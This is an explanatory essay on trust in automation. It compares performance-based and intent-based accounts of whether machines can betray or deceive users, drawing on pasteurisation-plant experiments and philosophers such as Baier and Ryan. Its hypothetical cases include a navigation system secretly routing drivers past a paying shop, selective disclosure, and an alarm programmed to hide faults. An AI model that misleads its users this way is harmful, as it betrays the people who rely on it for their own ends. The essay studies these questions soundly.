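# Can automated systems betray or deceive the people who trust them?

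## The disagreement and the terms it uses

Engineers, psychologists and philosophers who study trust in automation ask why people rely on machines such as autopilots, robots, navigation systems and chatbots, and what happens to that reliance after a machine fails. They disagree about what this trust consists of. Some treat it as an expectation about performance, which a machine meets or fails to meet. Others hold that people also see intentions, honesty and loyalty in machines, so a machine can deceive or betray them, or at least leave them feeling that it has.

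In a hypothetical case, a driver follows a navigation system across a city every morning. One day it sends her down a slow street because its map lacks a new bypass, and she arrives ten minutes late. A month later it sends her down the same street and she is ten minutes late again, but this time the map is accurate. The company that runs the system takes money from a shop on that street and has set the software to route cars past it. The two traditions disagree about whether the failure of trust is the same on both mornings.

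### Trust, reliance and their grounds

From here on, trust means an attitude of accepting vulnerability to another party because one expects something good from it. Reliance means acting on the assumption that a person or thing will do something, with no view about its motives. The driver relies on the system whenever she turns where it tells her to. She could do that without trusting it, if she were lost and had no better option, or she could trust it and still take the bus. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 engineering review by Lee and See, also distinguishes trust as an attitude from reliance as a behaviour.

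*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The definition comes from research on workplaces, and Lee and See call it the most widely used. The willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, and it must hold whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party.

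In their model this expectation has three grounds. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular domain, so an employer may trust an analyst with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party seems to want to do good to the person trusting them, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable, so someone who sticks faithfully to the principle of profit at any cost does not count as having integrity unless the person trusting them accepts that principle.

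A person can have some of the three qualities, ability, benevolence and integrity, without having them all. Mayer and colleagues imagine a junior employee choosing a mentor. A capable and upright mentor with no attachment to the employee might still report a mistake the employee had confided, because the company would benefit from knowing about it. A kind mentor who doesn't understand the organisation might do serious damage while trying to help.

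Under this model, the driver's two mornings involve different failures. The outdated map is a failure of ability. On the morning of the sponsored route, the system's ability is not at fault, since its map shows the bypass. The system lacks benevolence, and probably integrity as well, unless the driver knew about the sponsor and accepted the arrangement in exchange for a free service.

A perfectly regular detour would not help either. Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability is not enough for trust. In their example, a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, and nobody brings it because everyone can predict the punishment.

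The definition covers only a party "perceived to act and react with volition", which complicates applying it to software. If the driver sees the navigation system as a mere mechanism, she doesn't trust it in this sense. The definition does apply to her attitude if she sees the system as something that chooses, whether or not it actually does.

### Betrayal, deception and attributed intent

Betrayal is a breach of trust that wrongs the person who trusted, rather than only disappointing her. A driver who has been wronged has a complaint against somebody, and not just bad luck. Some papers define betrayal more broadly or more narrowly. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a paper on the ethics of AI, applies the word whenever the trusted party fails to act as expected or as promised, so even the outdated map betrays the driver. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), Wacquez,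 Zibetti and colleagues take the contrast between disappointment and betrayal from the philosopher Annette Baier, and hold that betrayal requires both self-interest and an intention to harm. By that standard the sponsored route may not be a betrayal either, even when the whole company is considered, because the company wants the shop's money and doesn't intend to hurt anyone. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the driver was betrayed, because they define the word differently.

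Deception is causing a false belief in another party. Definitions differ on whether the deceiver must intend it. If intent isn't required, the old map's error counts as deception too, because it leaves the driver with a false belief about which street is fastest. Deception does not require a false statement. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), which separates strategic deception from failures of reliability, points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. For example, the sponsored system could give an accurate travel time for the shop's street and leave out the bypass.

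Attributed intent is intent that people ascribe to a system, whether or not the system has any. Small changes in description can introduce it. Banks (2025) notes in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, a set of interviews with 28 non-experts, that people may come to see a machine's lack of response as a refusal. Banks separates functional badness (the machine is broken, inaccurate or slow) from moral badness (it violates a norm), and adds that the same event can be only functional to one person and moral to another. In one scenario that Banks wrote to represent betrayal, which is similar to the sponsored route, an AI gives a user the deeper answer he asked for, then reveals that it is also using the whole chat history to improve its own performance and profitability.

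### The two accounts

On the performance-based account, trust in a system is an expectation about how well and how reliably it works, and failure can only disappoint. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, puts this most plainly when describing the older literature on automation, where systems are "motiveless" and people worry only about their reliability and ability, not about being deceived or exploited by them. The practical aim is calibration, which means matching a person's trust in a system to what the system can do. After either slow morning, the driver should lower her estimate of how often the system finds a good route and follow it a little less. The account is simple because it appeals only to things in the machine that an engineer could measure. Its supporters can also answer anyone who thinks the sponsored route is obviously worse. *Who to Trust,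 How and Why* describes a "duality of trust", in which people rely on a technology and trust its supplier. So the driver may well have been betrayed, but by the company, with the software only as the means. Lee and See similarly note that automation lacks intentionality of its own but embodies that of its designers.

On the intent-based account, people can also trust a system because of the intent they attribute to it, and that trust can be betrayed. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, treat trust as a set of expectations based on beliefs about the other party's abilities, intentions and commitments, and they use one framework for people, robots and even animals. Researchers in this tradition measure two parts of trust. Performance trust concerns reliability and capability. Moral trust concerns honesty, integrity and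 benevolence, and some authors call a similar category relation-based trust. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) grants that people care mostly about performance in machines, but argues that they sometimes have good reason to consider more than that. Its example is a weapon whose reliability in finding targets may be no guide to its moral characteristics, although the law and ethics of war sometimes require holding fire. Ordinary software raises a milder version of the problem once it acts for its user. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) observes that when an AI agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge whether the agent should have done it at all, as well as whether it did it correctly.

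Each account may fit some machines better than others. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, that compared 20 AI systems. Both performance and morality were associated with overall trust, but performance was the stronger indicator for some systems, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. Navigation is therefore a rather hard test for the intent-based account. If drivers resent a sponsored route more than an equally slow one chosen by mistake, that would be stronger evidence for that account than the same finding about a weapon.

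### Three separate questions

"Can a machine betray someone?" combines three questions. The conceptual question is whether a machine is the kind of thing that can betray. The psychological question is whether people react as if a machine had betrayed them. The predictive question is which account better predicts whether people keep relying on the system afterwards, whom they blame, and whether their trust recovers.

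A common argument draws a conclusion about users from premises about machines. Its premises are that machines have no motives and so cannot betray, and that trust in a machine is therefore only reliance. Its conclusion is that researchers need to measure only performance. The premises may be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because it depends on what goes on in users. Everett and colleagues write that even if philosophers are correct that AI cannot take part in a relationship of trust, whether people treat it as if it could is "an entirely separate question". They cite another preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Wacquez and colleagues write that a robot cannot strictly betray, but that people project expectations about proper conduct onto robots, and that a breach can produce emotions and behaviour similar to those that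 follow a breach between humans.

The psychological answer does not settle the predictive question either. Boyd (2024), in *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, imagines missing an early flight because his alarm clock didn't go off. He may well feel betrayed and never rely on the clock again, even though he didn't think it wished him well. He had only stopped asking whether it would work, which the philosopher Thi Nguyen calls an "unquestioning attitude". The feeling is real, but the performance-based account still predicts that he will stop using the clock because it failed.

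People can also act differently from how they feel. In a cross-cultural preprint that Everett and colleagues describe, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. A person's claim that a machine betrayed them is decent evidence on the psychological question, but much weaker evidence about what that person will do next.

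### Where the predictions differ

To test the accounts against each other, researchers need situations where the accounts predict different behaviour, and these are harder to arrange than the driver's story suggests. A performance-based theorist can explain a stronger reaction to the sponsored route without mentioning intent, because an update fixes an old map, while a sponsorship contract keeps running and more sponsors may join next month. If the driver expects one more slow morning after the map error but ten more after learning of the contract, she has good reason to cut her reliance further in the sponsored case on performance alone. A fair comparison therefore has to equalise both the loss and the future losses it leads people to expect. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) proposed an experiment that equalises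 the loss by having a robot commit two failures of equal magnitude in a search-and-rescue task, one of performance and one of morals.

"Sorry, we have updated the map" includes information about future performance and a bare "sorry" does not, so only the bare apology can distinguish between the accounts. Under the intent-based account, its effect should depend on whether the violation was one of competence, meaning a failure of skill, or integrity, meaning a breach of trust through dishonesty or broken principle. Research on trust between people already uses this distinction. A 2004 paper by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, cited in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), compared apology with denial as ways to repair trust after each kind of violation.

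Another test measures betrayal aversion, which is unwillingness to risk a loss caused by a trusted party, beyond the unwillingness to risk an equal loss from chance. Suppose someone accepts a gamble once a lottery offers a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome, but insists on 60 per cent when another party's choice decides the outcome. The ten-point gap measures this person's betrayal aversion. If a machine took the other party's place, the gap might vanish or even reverse. Boyd suggests that people who think they are surrounded by liars could turn to a chatbot because it has no intention to deceive them. That would be a problem for the performance-based account too, since these people would be choosing the machine for its lack of motives rather than its accuracy.

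Finally, researchers can ask whether moral words make sense to people as descriptions of machines. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the words in Malle and Ullman's widely available questionnaire on human-robot interaction. Its moral half includes "sincere", "candid", "principled" and "has integrity". Respondents can answer "Does Not Fit" instead of giving a rating, and they do so more often for simpler robots, especially for the moral words.

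| Comparison | Performance-based account predicts | Intent-based account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal losses from accident and from apparent choice, with equal prospects of a repeat | Trust and reliance fall by the same amount | Trust and reliance fall further after apparent choice |
| A bare apology, with no repair | Little effect, whatever the cause of the failure | More help after a competence violation than after an integrity violation, where it admits a bad motive |
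| Premium paid to avoid betrayal by a machine | None: people treat the machine like a lottery with the same odds | A positive premium wherever people attribute intent that could turn against them |
| Moral words applied to machines | People reject them, or use them as synonyms for "reliable" | People accept them for some machines, and their answers predict behaviour that reliability ratings miss |

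## Trust as an expectation of performance

The performance-based account developed through experiments on people who supervise industrial plants, but it began with theories of trust between people. In papers from 1987 and 1994, Muir asked how far two such theories apply to an operator's trust in an automatic controller. Barber, a sociologist, had written that trust consists of three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that people will do their jobs competently, and that they will put someone else's interests before their own when their position requires it. He called the last of these fiduciary responsibility. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied close relationships, thought that trust grows in stages, from the predictability of a partner's acts, to the dependability of the partner's character, to faith in the partner's motives.

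Muir crossed the two theories in a table, which Jieun Lee (2020) reproduces in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Some entries describe computers that act "decently" and machines with "a responsible nature", which is surprising language for an engineering paper.

The questionnaire about a pump that Muir and Moray gave their operators, which Jieun Lee later translated into Japanese, leaves out most of this moral content. To rate responsibility, operators judged how well the pump performs the task it was designed to do. To rate faith, they judged whether it would cope with other states of the system in the future. They could answer both questions without any view on whether the pump, or anyone behind it, meant well.

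### Performance, process and purpose

In 1992 Lee and Moray named three grounds for trusting a machine: performance, process and purpose. Lee and See kept the names in 2004 and matched them to ability, integrity and benevolence, which Mayer and colleagues had proposed for trust between people. (Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, credit Lee and Moray with adapting the model of Mayer and colleagues, but that model came out three years after Lee and Moray's paper.)

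Performance is what the automation does and has done so far, including how reliable and predictable it has been. This concept replaces ability and differs little from it. For the driver with the navigation system, performance is the share of mornings when the system finds the fastest street.

Process is how the automation works, specifically whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. It takes the place of integrity, and the meaning shifts from principles that others accept to rules that a user can understand and that serve the user's ends. The sponsored route fails this test because a rule that favours the shop's street doesn't get the driver across the city quickly. That makes the rule unsuitable, but nothing in the definition of process makes it dishonest.

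Purpose, the reason somebody built the automation, stands in for benevolence. Lee and See define it as the degree to which people use the automation within the designers' intent, which is very different from wanting to do good to the person who trusts.

Operators also use one ground for trust to infer another. Someone who has watched a pump hold its rate for a week may infer that its algorithm is sound, and someone who knows what the designers wanted can guess how the pump will perform before using it. According to Lee and See, trust can be quite stable when it rests on several grounds but fragile when it rests on only one.

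### Calibration, resolution and specificity

If trust is an expectation about performance, it can be wrong, and Lee and See distinguish several ways this happens. Calibration can fail in two directions. Overtrust means expecting more than the machine can do, and it leads to misuse, such as leaving an autopilot alone when it needs watching. People who distrust a machine expect less than it can do, which leads to disuse, where they reject a machine that would have helped them.

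Suppose a plant has an alarm for pump faults, and a fault develops on 50 of every 1,000 shifts. The alarm has a hit rate of 90 per cent, so it rings for 45 of the 50 faults and misses five. Its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, so it also rings on 95 of the 950 shifts with no fault. Of its 140 rings, only 45, or about 32 per cent, signal a real fault. It stays silent on 860 shifts, and five of those have a fault.

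Three operators all know how common faults are, but each has a different estimate of the alarm.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of rings that are real | Silent shifts that hide a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm itself | 90% | 10% | 32% | 1 in 172 | |
| Ana's estimate | 98% | 2% | 72% | 1 in 932 | Overtrusts both the ring and the silence |
| Ben's estimate | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1 in 34 | Distrusts both |
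| Dora's estimate | 98% | 30% | 15% | 1 in 666 | Distrusts the ring, overtrusts the silence |

Ana will shut the pump down too readily when the alarm rings and check it too rarely when the alarm is quiet. Ben will ignore rings that he should investigate and waste time on inspections. Dora makes one mistake from trusting the alarm too much and another from trusting it too little, so her answer to "how much do you trust the alarm?" would reveal neither mistake.

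Dora's case shows why Lee and See add specificity. Functional specificity means separate levels of trust for separate parts or functions of a machine. Temporal specificity means trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. If steam from the weekly cleaning sets the alarm off, an operator with high temporal specificity discounts a ring on cleaning day but takes one seriously the next morning. Resolution is the degree to which differences in trust reflect differences in capability. If the plant bought a second alarm with a hit rate of 50 per cent and Ana put it at 95, just below the first, her trust would have poor resolution.

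This framework can handle some deliberate bad behaviour. If the alarm's maker has programmed it to stay silent about faults that the warranty covers, an operator with good functional specificity treats this as a hit rate of zero for that class of fault. She inspects those parts by hand and is safe, whether or not she considers the maker's motive. The framework is weaker in the first few months, before she has seen the alarm miss any warranty faults. Its record then gives her no reason to suspect it, and only knowledge of the motive would warn her.

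### The milk plant

Most of the early experimental evidence comes from a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. Jieun Lee, who rebuilt the program, describes how raw milk flows from a vat through a heater while the operator tries to pasteurise as much of it as possible. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the start. The operator sets the heating by hand but can either set the pump rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The simulation yields a rating of trust and, separately, a record of the operator's reliance on the controller.

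In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) could make the pump deliver a different flow from the one requested, or make its display report a different flow from the real one. Each kind of error could be constant or random. They called a display that showed the true rate "honest". A false display was the closest these experiments came to a deceptive machine, but nobody stood to gain from the false reading.

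Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even an error that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation they trusted and monitored it less, and they took over by hand from the automation they didn't trust. According to Lee and See, a small unpredictable fault also reduced trust more than a large constant one. This makes sense if trust is about getting the job done, because an operator can correct for a constant error but not for a random one. If a pump always delivers 10 per cent too much, an operator who wants 22 litres a second can ask for 20.

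Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of the pump spread to another function of the same pump, but not to an independent component of the plant. That fits a mechanical explanation, since two functions of one pump may share a defect. An operator who suspected the manufacturer of cheating would have had reason to doubt its other products too. This suggests that operators were thinking about a bad pump, although the experiment gave them no reason to think about the maker.

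Some of these findings did not hold up well when Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan. After Lee dropped three who let the plant crash, a random display error did lower trust, from 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale, but the type of control error had no reliable main effect on overall trust. In the original experiment, the best predictor of overall trust was faith at the start, then dependability, and later predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had hypothesized. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout. FORRT's atlas of replication attempts classes this replication of *Trust in automation. Part II* as failed.

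The replication also reversed a result that looks important for the dispute over intent. Competence was the better predictor of trust in 1996, but "responsibility" was the better predictor in eight of nine conditions in Jieun Lee's data. The responsibility item was about whether the pump does the task it was designed for, so the reversal doesn't show that people's trust was moral. Answers to that item also correlated with answers about competence at between 0.64 and 0.97. With nine people and two nearly interchangeable questions, small differences can determine which one predicts trust better.

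### How trust moves from one trial to the next

Lee and Moray used the same kind of plant to follow trust over time. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the design in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Over three days, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40, one transient and the other continuous. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed.

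Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings. In shorter notation it is

$$T_t = \phi_1 T_{t-1} + A_1 P_t + A_1\phi_2 P_{t-1} + A_2 F_t + A_2\phi_3 F_{t-1} + a_t$$

where $T_t$ is trust after trial $t$, $P_t$ is the plant's performance on that trial (its output of pasteurised milk), and $F_t$ is the pump fault, if there was one. The first term carries over a share $\phi_1$ of the previous rating, so trust has inertia. $A_1$ sets how far trust moves with current output, and $A_2$, which should be negative, sets how much a current fault costs. The terms with $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ let the previous trial's output and fault matter as well. The last term, $a_t$, is whatever the others leave unexplained.

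As an invented example, suppose $\phi_1$ is 0.6, a fault lowers trust by 3 points, and the other terms are ignored. After a fault that lasts one trial, trust is 3 points lower than it would have been, then 1.8, then about 1.1, and the gap keeps shrinking towards zero. If the fault continues, the gap grows from 3 points to 4.8 to 5.9 and levels off at 7.5. Lee and See report roughly this pattern for the two kinds of fault, but they also found that under a lasting fault, trust stopped falling once operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. In the equation, that recovery has to come through output, which rises as operators get more milk out of a faulty pump.

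The equation does not include the reason the pump failed. A blocked valve and a deliberate slowdown of the same size would both enter as $F_t$, with the same $A_2$. This lets us state the disagreement between the two accounts fairly precisely. If people respond only to performance, one value of $A_2$ should fit every cause of failure, provided the causes leave people expecting the same future performance. If attributed intent matters independently of performance, a failure that looks deliberate needs a larger value of $A_2$ or a separate term.

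Lee and Moray extended the approach in 1994 from what people say to what they do. The most quoted result is that a model of this type explains between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in operators' use of the automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) gives the range as 60.9 to 86.5 per cent and lists the model's inputs as trust, the operators' confidence in their own manual control, and an individual bias that matched each person's general attitude to automation. Performance enters the model only through its effect on trust and confidence, so the range doesn't measure how strongly performance predicts trust.

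Self-confidence also matters outside the plant. Lee and See describe a study of a vehicle navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. A driver who knows the streets has a better alternative to the aid, so the same error gives her more reason to switch it off.

Lee and See also describe a feedback loop that makes lost trust hard to regain. An operator who distrusts the automatic pump runs it by hand, so she can't see whether the controller has improved, and her trust stays low for lack of evidence. An observer could mistake this for a grudge, so slow recovery of trust after a failure is weak evidence that anyone feels betrayed.

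### How closely trust follows performance

Yang and colleagues report that people consistently trust an aid more at the end of an experiment if it is more reliable. The shape of this relationship is less clear. Lee and See found some evidence that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below a certain level, but three studies estimated that level at 90, 70 and 60 per cent. A 2007 meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which Yang and colleagues cite, put a threshold at 70 per cent, but for people's performance on the task rather than their trust. An automated aid improves performance above that level and may harm it below.

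Yang and colleagues' own experiment shows that even trust in a plain decision aid depends on more than how often the aid succeeds. They asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before. On each of 40 trials, participants made a first choice, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether they were right, and rated their trust. The aid was correct 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Failures changed trust more than successes did. A failure lowered trust more when the participant ended up with the wrong answer than when she overruled the aid and got it right. A success raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong.

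These are biases in judging performance, and they arose with an aid that only picked left or right. A defender of the performance-based account can cite them against the argument that people who react to a failure out of proportion to its size must be reacting to a betrayal. Yang and colleagues got uneven reactions without suggesting that the aid had a motive. A fair comparison between an accident and a deliberate act therefore requires equal error rates, equally bad outcomes, and participants who were equally able to do the task alone.

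### The same controller, presented as a person

Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) came closest to testing intent in the pasteurisation plant. According to Lee and See, participants ran a semi-automatic plant and could hand over control of the pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller. Others believed they were handing it to another operator, but the same automatic controller took over. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from what participants believed about their partner.

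Trust developed similarly in both groups and fell quickly when the partner's performance got worse. This is good evidence for the performance-based account, because trust should have followed a different course in each group if people trusted a human colleague on quite different grounds from a machine.

The decision to delegate did differ. Participants who thought they came across as less trustworthy handed over control more often to the supposed human, but this belief played no part when they worked with the machine. Trust was also more closely tied to delegation in the machine condition. One explanation is that operators feel solely responsible for a plant they run with a machine, but share responsibility with a colleague. So believing that they were working with a person changed how participants thought about their own standing and duties, while their reaction to poor work stayed much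 the same.

But the supposed colleague could fail only by being bad at the job. Participants could attribute the pump's worsening performance to a lack of skill. The study had no condition in which the colleague slacked off to save effort or sent a false report to win a bonus. It shows that incompetence damages trust about equally whether the incompetent party is a person or a machine. That result is consistent with the intent-based account, which also treats a competence violation as a failure of skill.

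### Whether purpose lets intent back in

Lee and See found purpose the hardest basis of trust to apply to machines, because automation "lacks intentionality". Between people, purpose covers loyalty, benevolence and shared values, which they called the most central elements of trust. For automation, they replaced these with the designers' intentions. Writing in 2004, long before chatbots were in general use, they added that people may attribute motives to the machine itself, especially as it becomes sophisticated and takes on human features such as speech.

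Lee and See's definition of purpose can therefore be read in two ways. On the first reading, purpose concerns whether people use the automation as its designers intended. The sponsored navigation system meets this standard, since a driver who follows it past the shop is using it as the company wants. On the second reading, purpose reflects a belief that the trusted party is well disposed towards the person who trusts it, a standard the sponsored system does not meet. When Lee and See sorted earlier findings under their three headings, they put loyalty and motivation to lie under purpose, which fits only the second reading.

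Later questionnaires have handled the difficulty in different ways. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) review several of them in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*. In Körber's, the part that corresponds to purpose is called "intention of developers", which attributes any good or bad will to people rather than to the machine. Cui and colleagues also wrote their own scale. After people had used a product, their answers fell into three groups, performance, process and purpose, as Lee and See would predict. Before use, the answers fell into only two. At least for these products, people seem to distinguish all three grounds only with experience. Liao and Sundar directly include benevolent intention among the grounds for trusting an AI system.

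A defender of the performance-based account can say that purpose matters only as evidence about performance. An operator who knows that the alarm's maker wants to avoid warranty claims can guess which faults the alarm will miss, just as the driver who knows about the sponsorship contract can expect more slow mornings. Lee and See's point that people infer performance from purpose supports this view.

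That answer would fail if knowing about the sponsor lowered a driver's trust even when her forecast stayed the same. Lee and See's theory allows for that result, because loyalty and goodwill are among its grounds for trust. They also held that trust is partly a feeling and that it affects behaviour more through emotion than through calculation. So their theory is less purely about performance than the plant experiments it draws on, and anyone who cites it to show that trust in machines depends only on reliability leaves out a third of the theory.

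### Machines that could only fail

The plant experiments probably could not have detected a reaction to intent, even if there had been one. The pump had no interests and no sponsor. In the replication, Jieun Lee told participants that settings might vary because of equipment problems, which gave them an innocent explanation before anything went wrong. Lee and Moray told their participants to judge the plant by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues remark that such wording may have led people to tie trust to performance and disregard everything else.

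Under these conditions, nobody sees any intent and only performance varies, so the two accounts predict the same thing: trust will follow performance. The experiments are strong evidence that performance matters a great deal to trust, but they can't show that nothing else matters.

A more recent experiment shows how easily a study's design can determine the answer to this question in advance. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a grid on a screen for odd circles alongside an automated searcher. The searcher counted every odd circle it crossed but reported only 20, 50 or 100 per cent of that count at the end of each trial. The researchers called this percentage its capability, and told participants that the searchers were helpful and varied in their ability to detect the circles. Trust increased with capability, as the performance-based account predicts.

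A searcher that finds ten circles and reports two could just as well be described as withholding eight, but participants had no way of knowing that it had found all ten. If half of them had learned this, the searcher's reports would have been equally useful to both groups. The performance-based account would then predict equal trust, and the intent-based account would predict less trust among those who knew.

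## Philosophical arguments over whether a machine can betray

If the people whom Dekarske and colleagues tested had learned that the searcher found ten circles and reported two, some might have said it had cheated them. Philosophers ask whether those people would be right, while psychologists can measure how many would say this and how they would act afterwards.

Philosophers usually propose a definition of trust and then look for a counterexample. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) uses the people of Königsberg as a counterexample to the idea that trusting someone is only confidently predicting what they will do. The townspeople supposedly told the time by Immanuel Kant's daily walk, so they relied on him. But if Kant had overslept one day, he would not have let them down the way a friend does by missing an appointment.

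Philosophers also ask what people would naturally say. "My phone battery betrayed me" sounds like a joke, unlike "my business partner betrayed me". But everyday speech is an unreliable guide. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that it makes sense to say "I trust my scale" or "I rely on my cardiologist", so intuitions about trusting AI are hard to test.

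Much of the debate is about whether emotions fit their objects. An emotion fits when its object has the features that the emotion presents it as having. For example, fear fits a tiger in the garden but not a tiger on television, even if the viewer is afraid. People can also lack an emotion that would fit. If a feeling of betrayal presents somebody as having wronged us, it fits only if somebody has wronged us.

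### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier thought that philosophers had neglected trust. Later writers mostly return to one sentence of hers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on trust: "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but the clock hasn't betrayed her. An employer who constantly watches an employee, and never lets him show what he would do unwatched, also relies on him without trusting him.

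The words "or at least let down" allow for something between betrayal and disappointment. In The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Baier ranked breaches of trust in descending order, from the treason that Elizabeth I said she had found in trust, through betrayal, to a mere let-down. A student who forgets a meeting with her teacher has breached his trust, but "betrayal" would be far too strong a word. A machine's failure might also fall between betrayal and disappointment, and an argument limited to those two extremes would leave out that possibility.

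Betrayal doesn't require a bad result either. Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, considers someone who does exactly what we trusted him to do, but only because somebody forced him, and who has still betrayed us. The driver with the sponsored navigation app could be in this position. Suppose an accident blocks the bypass one morning, the route the shop paid for is the fastest, and she arrives on time. If she still has a complaint against somebody, betrayal can't just be a severe kind of disappointment.

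### What turns reliance into trust

Most philosophers agree that trust involves reliance and something more. Baier proposed that the additional element is goodwill. When we trust people, we accept that they could harm us out of ill will but expect that they won't.

Richard Holton replied with the case of a confidence trickster. The trickster relies on his victim's goodwill, since a mean person wouldn't hand over the money, but he doesn't trust her. Holton thought that trust instead involves taking what he called the participant stance, as Stamatiou and Karakonstantis explain in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* Someone who takes this stance treats the other party as free to act and open to praise or blame, and is ready to feel betrayed by them. We normally take an objective stance towards inanimate objects, which doesn't include that readiness.

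Holton's condition mainly describes the person who trusts. A driver who thinks of her app as free to choose, and is ready to resent a bad choice, has taken the participant stance even if the app has no freedom. A philosopher who wants to exclude machines has to add that this stance is appropriate only towards beings that can answer for what they do.

Karen Jones kept the requirement of goodwill and added that we expect the other party to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. A friend meets this expectation by keeping a secret because it matters to us, but not by keeping it to stay out of trouble. Jones is often cited against trust in machines, but she wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). She probably meant firms and governments, which she counts as having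 wills, rather than robots. Still, her test is whether a thing has a will, which doesn't exclude something just because people built it.

Katherine Hawley distinguishes trust from mere reliance by appealing to commitment. On her account, we trust someone to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and we rely on them to meet it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. This explains why some cases involve neither attitude. If a neighbour never agreed to feed my cat, I don't distrust him when I ask somebody else. Commitments can be trivial, unspoken or part of a job, and people can meet them without warmth, as a surly bank clerk does when she counts the notes correctly.

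### Ryan's argument

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" that listed the technology itself among the things that should deserve trust. One of the group's members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) develops this objection in detail for systems that perform particular tasks, leaving aside hypothetical machines with general human abilities.

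1. Trusting someone involves more than predicting what they will do.
2. A party that we can properly trust must be able to act from goodwill towards us, or from a commitment for which we can hold them responsible.
3. AI systems feel nothing, so they cannot act from goodwill.
4. AI systems are not responsible for what they do, so they cannot have the right kind of commitment.
5. People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them, and when the systems fail, they disappoint people without betraying them.

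Ryan reaches this conclusion despite accepting that people can have confidence in AI, that AI can be competent, and that people are vulnerable to it, for instance in a driverless car. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis share his conclusion but call it absurd to say that a human can be vulnerable to an AI. They seem to mean vulnerable to betrayal, but whether an AI can betray anyone is the point in dispute.

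The phrase "cannot properly trust" also allows for mistaken trust. A user who wrongly believes that a chatbot cares about her may have every attitude that trust involves, and Ryan calls this misplaced trust. If his argument works, it shows that trust in AI is always a mistake, but not how often people make that mistake.

### Predicting people and trusting them

Ryan's best example for separating trust from prediction comes from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women know this. They can safely predict that he will behave, so they rely on him, but they don't trust him. If he misbehaved, he would disappoint them but not betray them, because they never trusted him.

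This is a good argument against the view that trust is only prediction, but a weaker argument that machines cannot betray. The employer is a human adult with full moral responsibility, and he could betray these women if they trusted him. He doesn't betray them in the example because they know his motives. He could still betray a new employee who thought he was simply decent.

People can also trust others without predicting that they will keep their word. Ryan, following Onora O'Neill, points out that people sign peace treaties with parties who have broken their word before, and grant them amnesties. Somebody who looked only at past behaviour could never do this.

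But even if trust is more than prediction, what it adds need not be a motive. Zanotti and colleagues describe an earlier account by Ferrario, Loi and Viganò in which a doctor begins by relying on a medical AI and updating her beliefs about how well it works. She comes to trust it when she stops checking and just uses it. This account distinguishes trust from mere reliance, as philosophers want, without attributing motives to the machine. Ryan would answer that the doctor is still only relying on it, with less effort. He needs a reason that doesn't already assume trust must involve motives, and the Königsberg example provides one. Kant's neighbours had presumably stopped checking whether he would appear, yet most readers don't think they trusted him.

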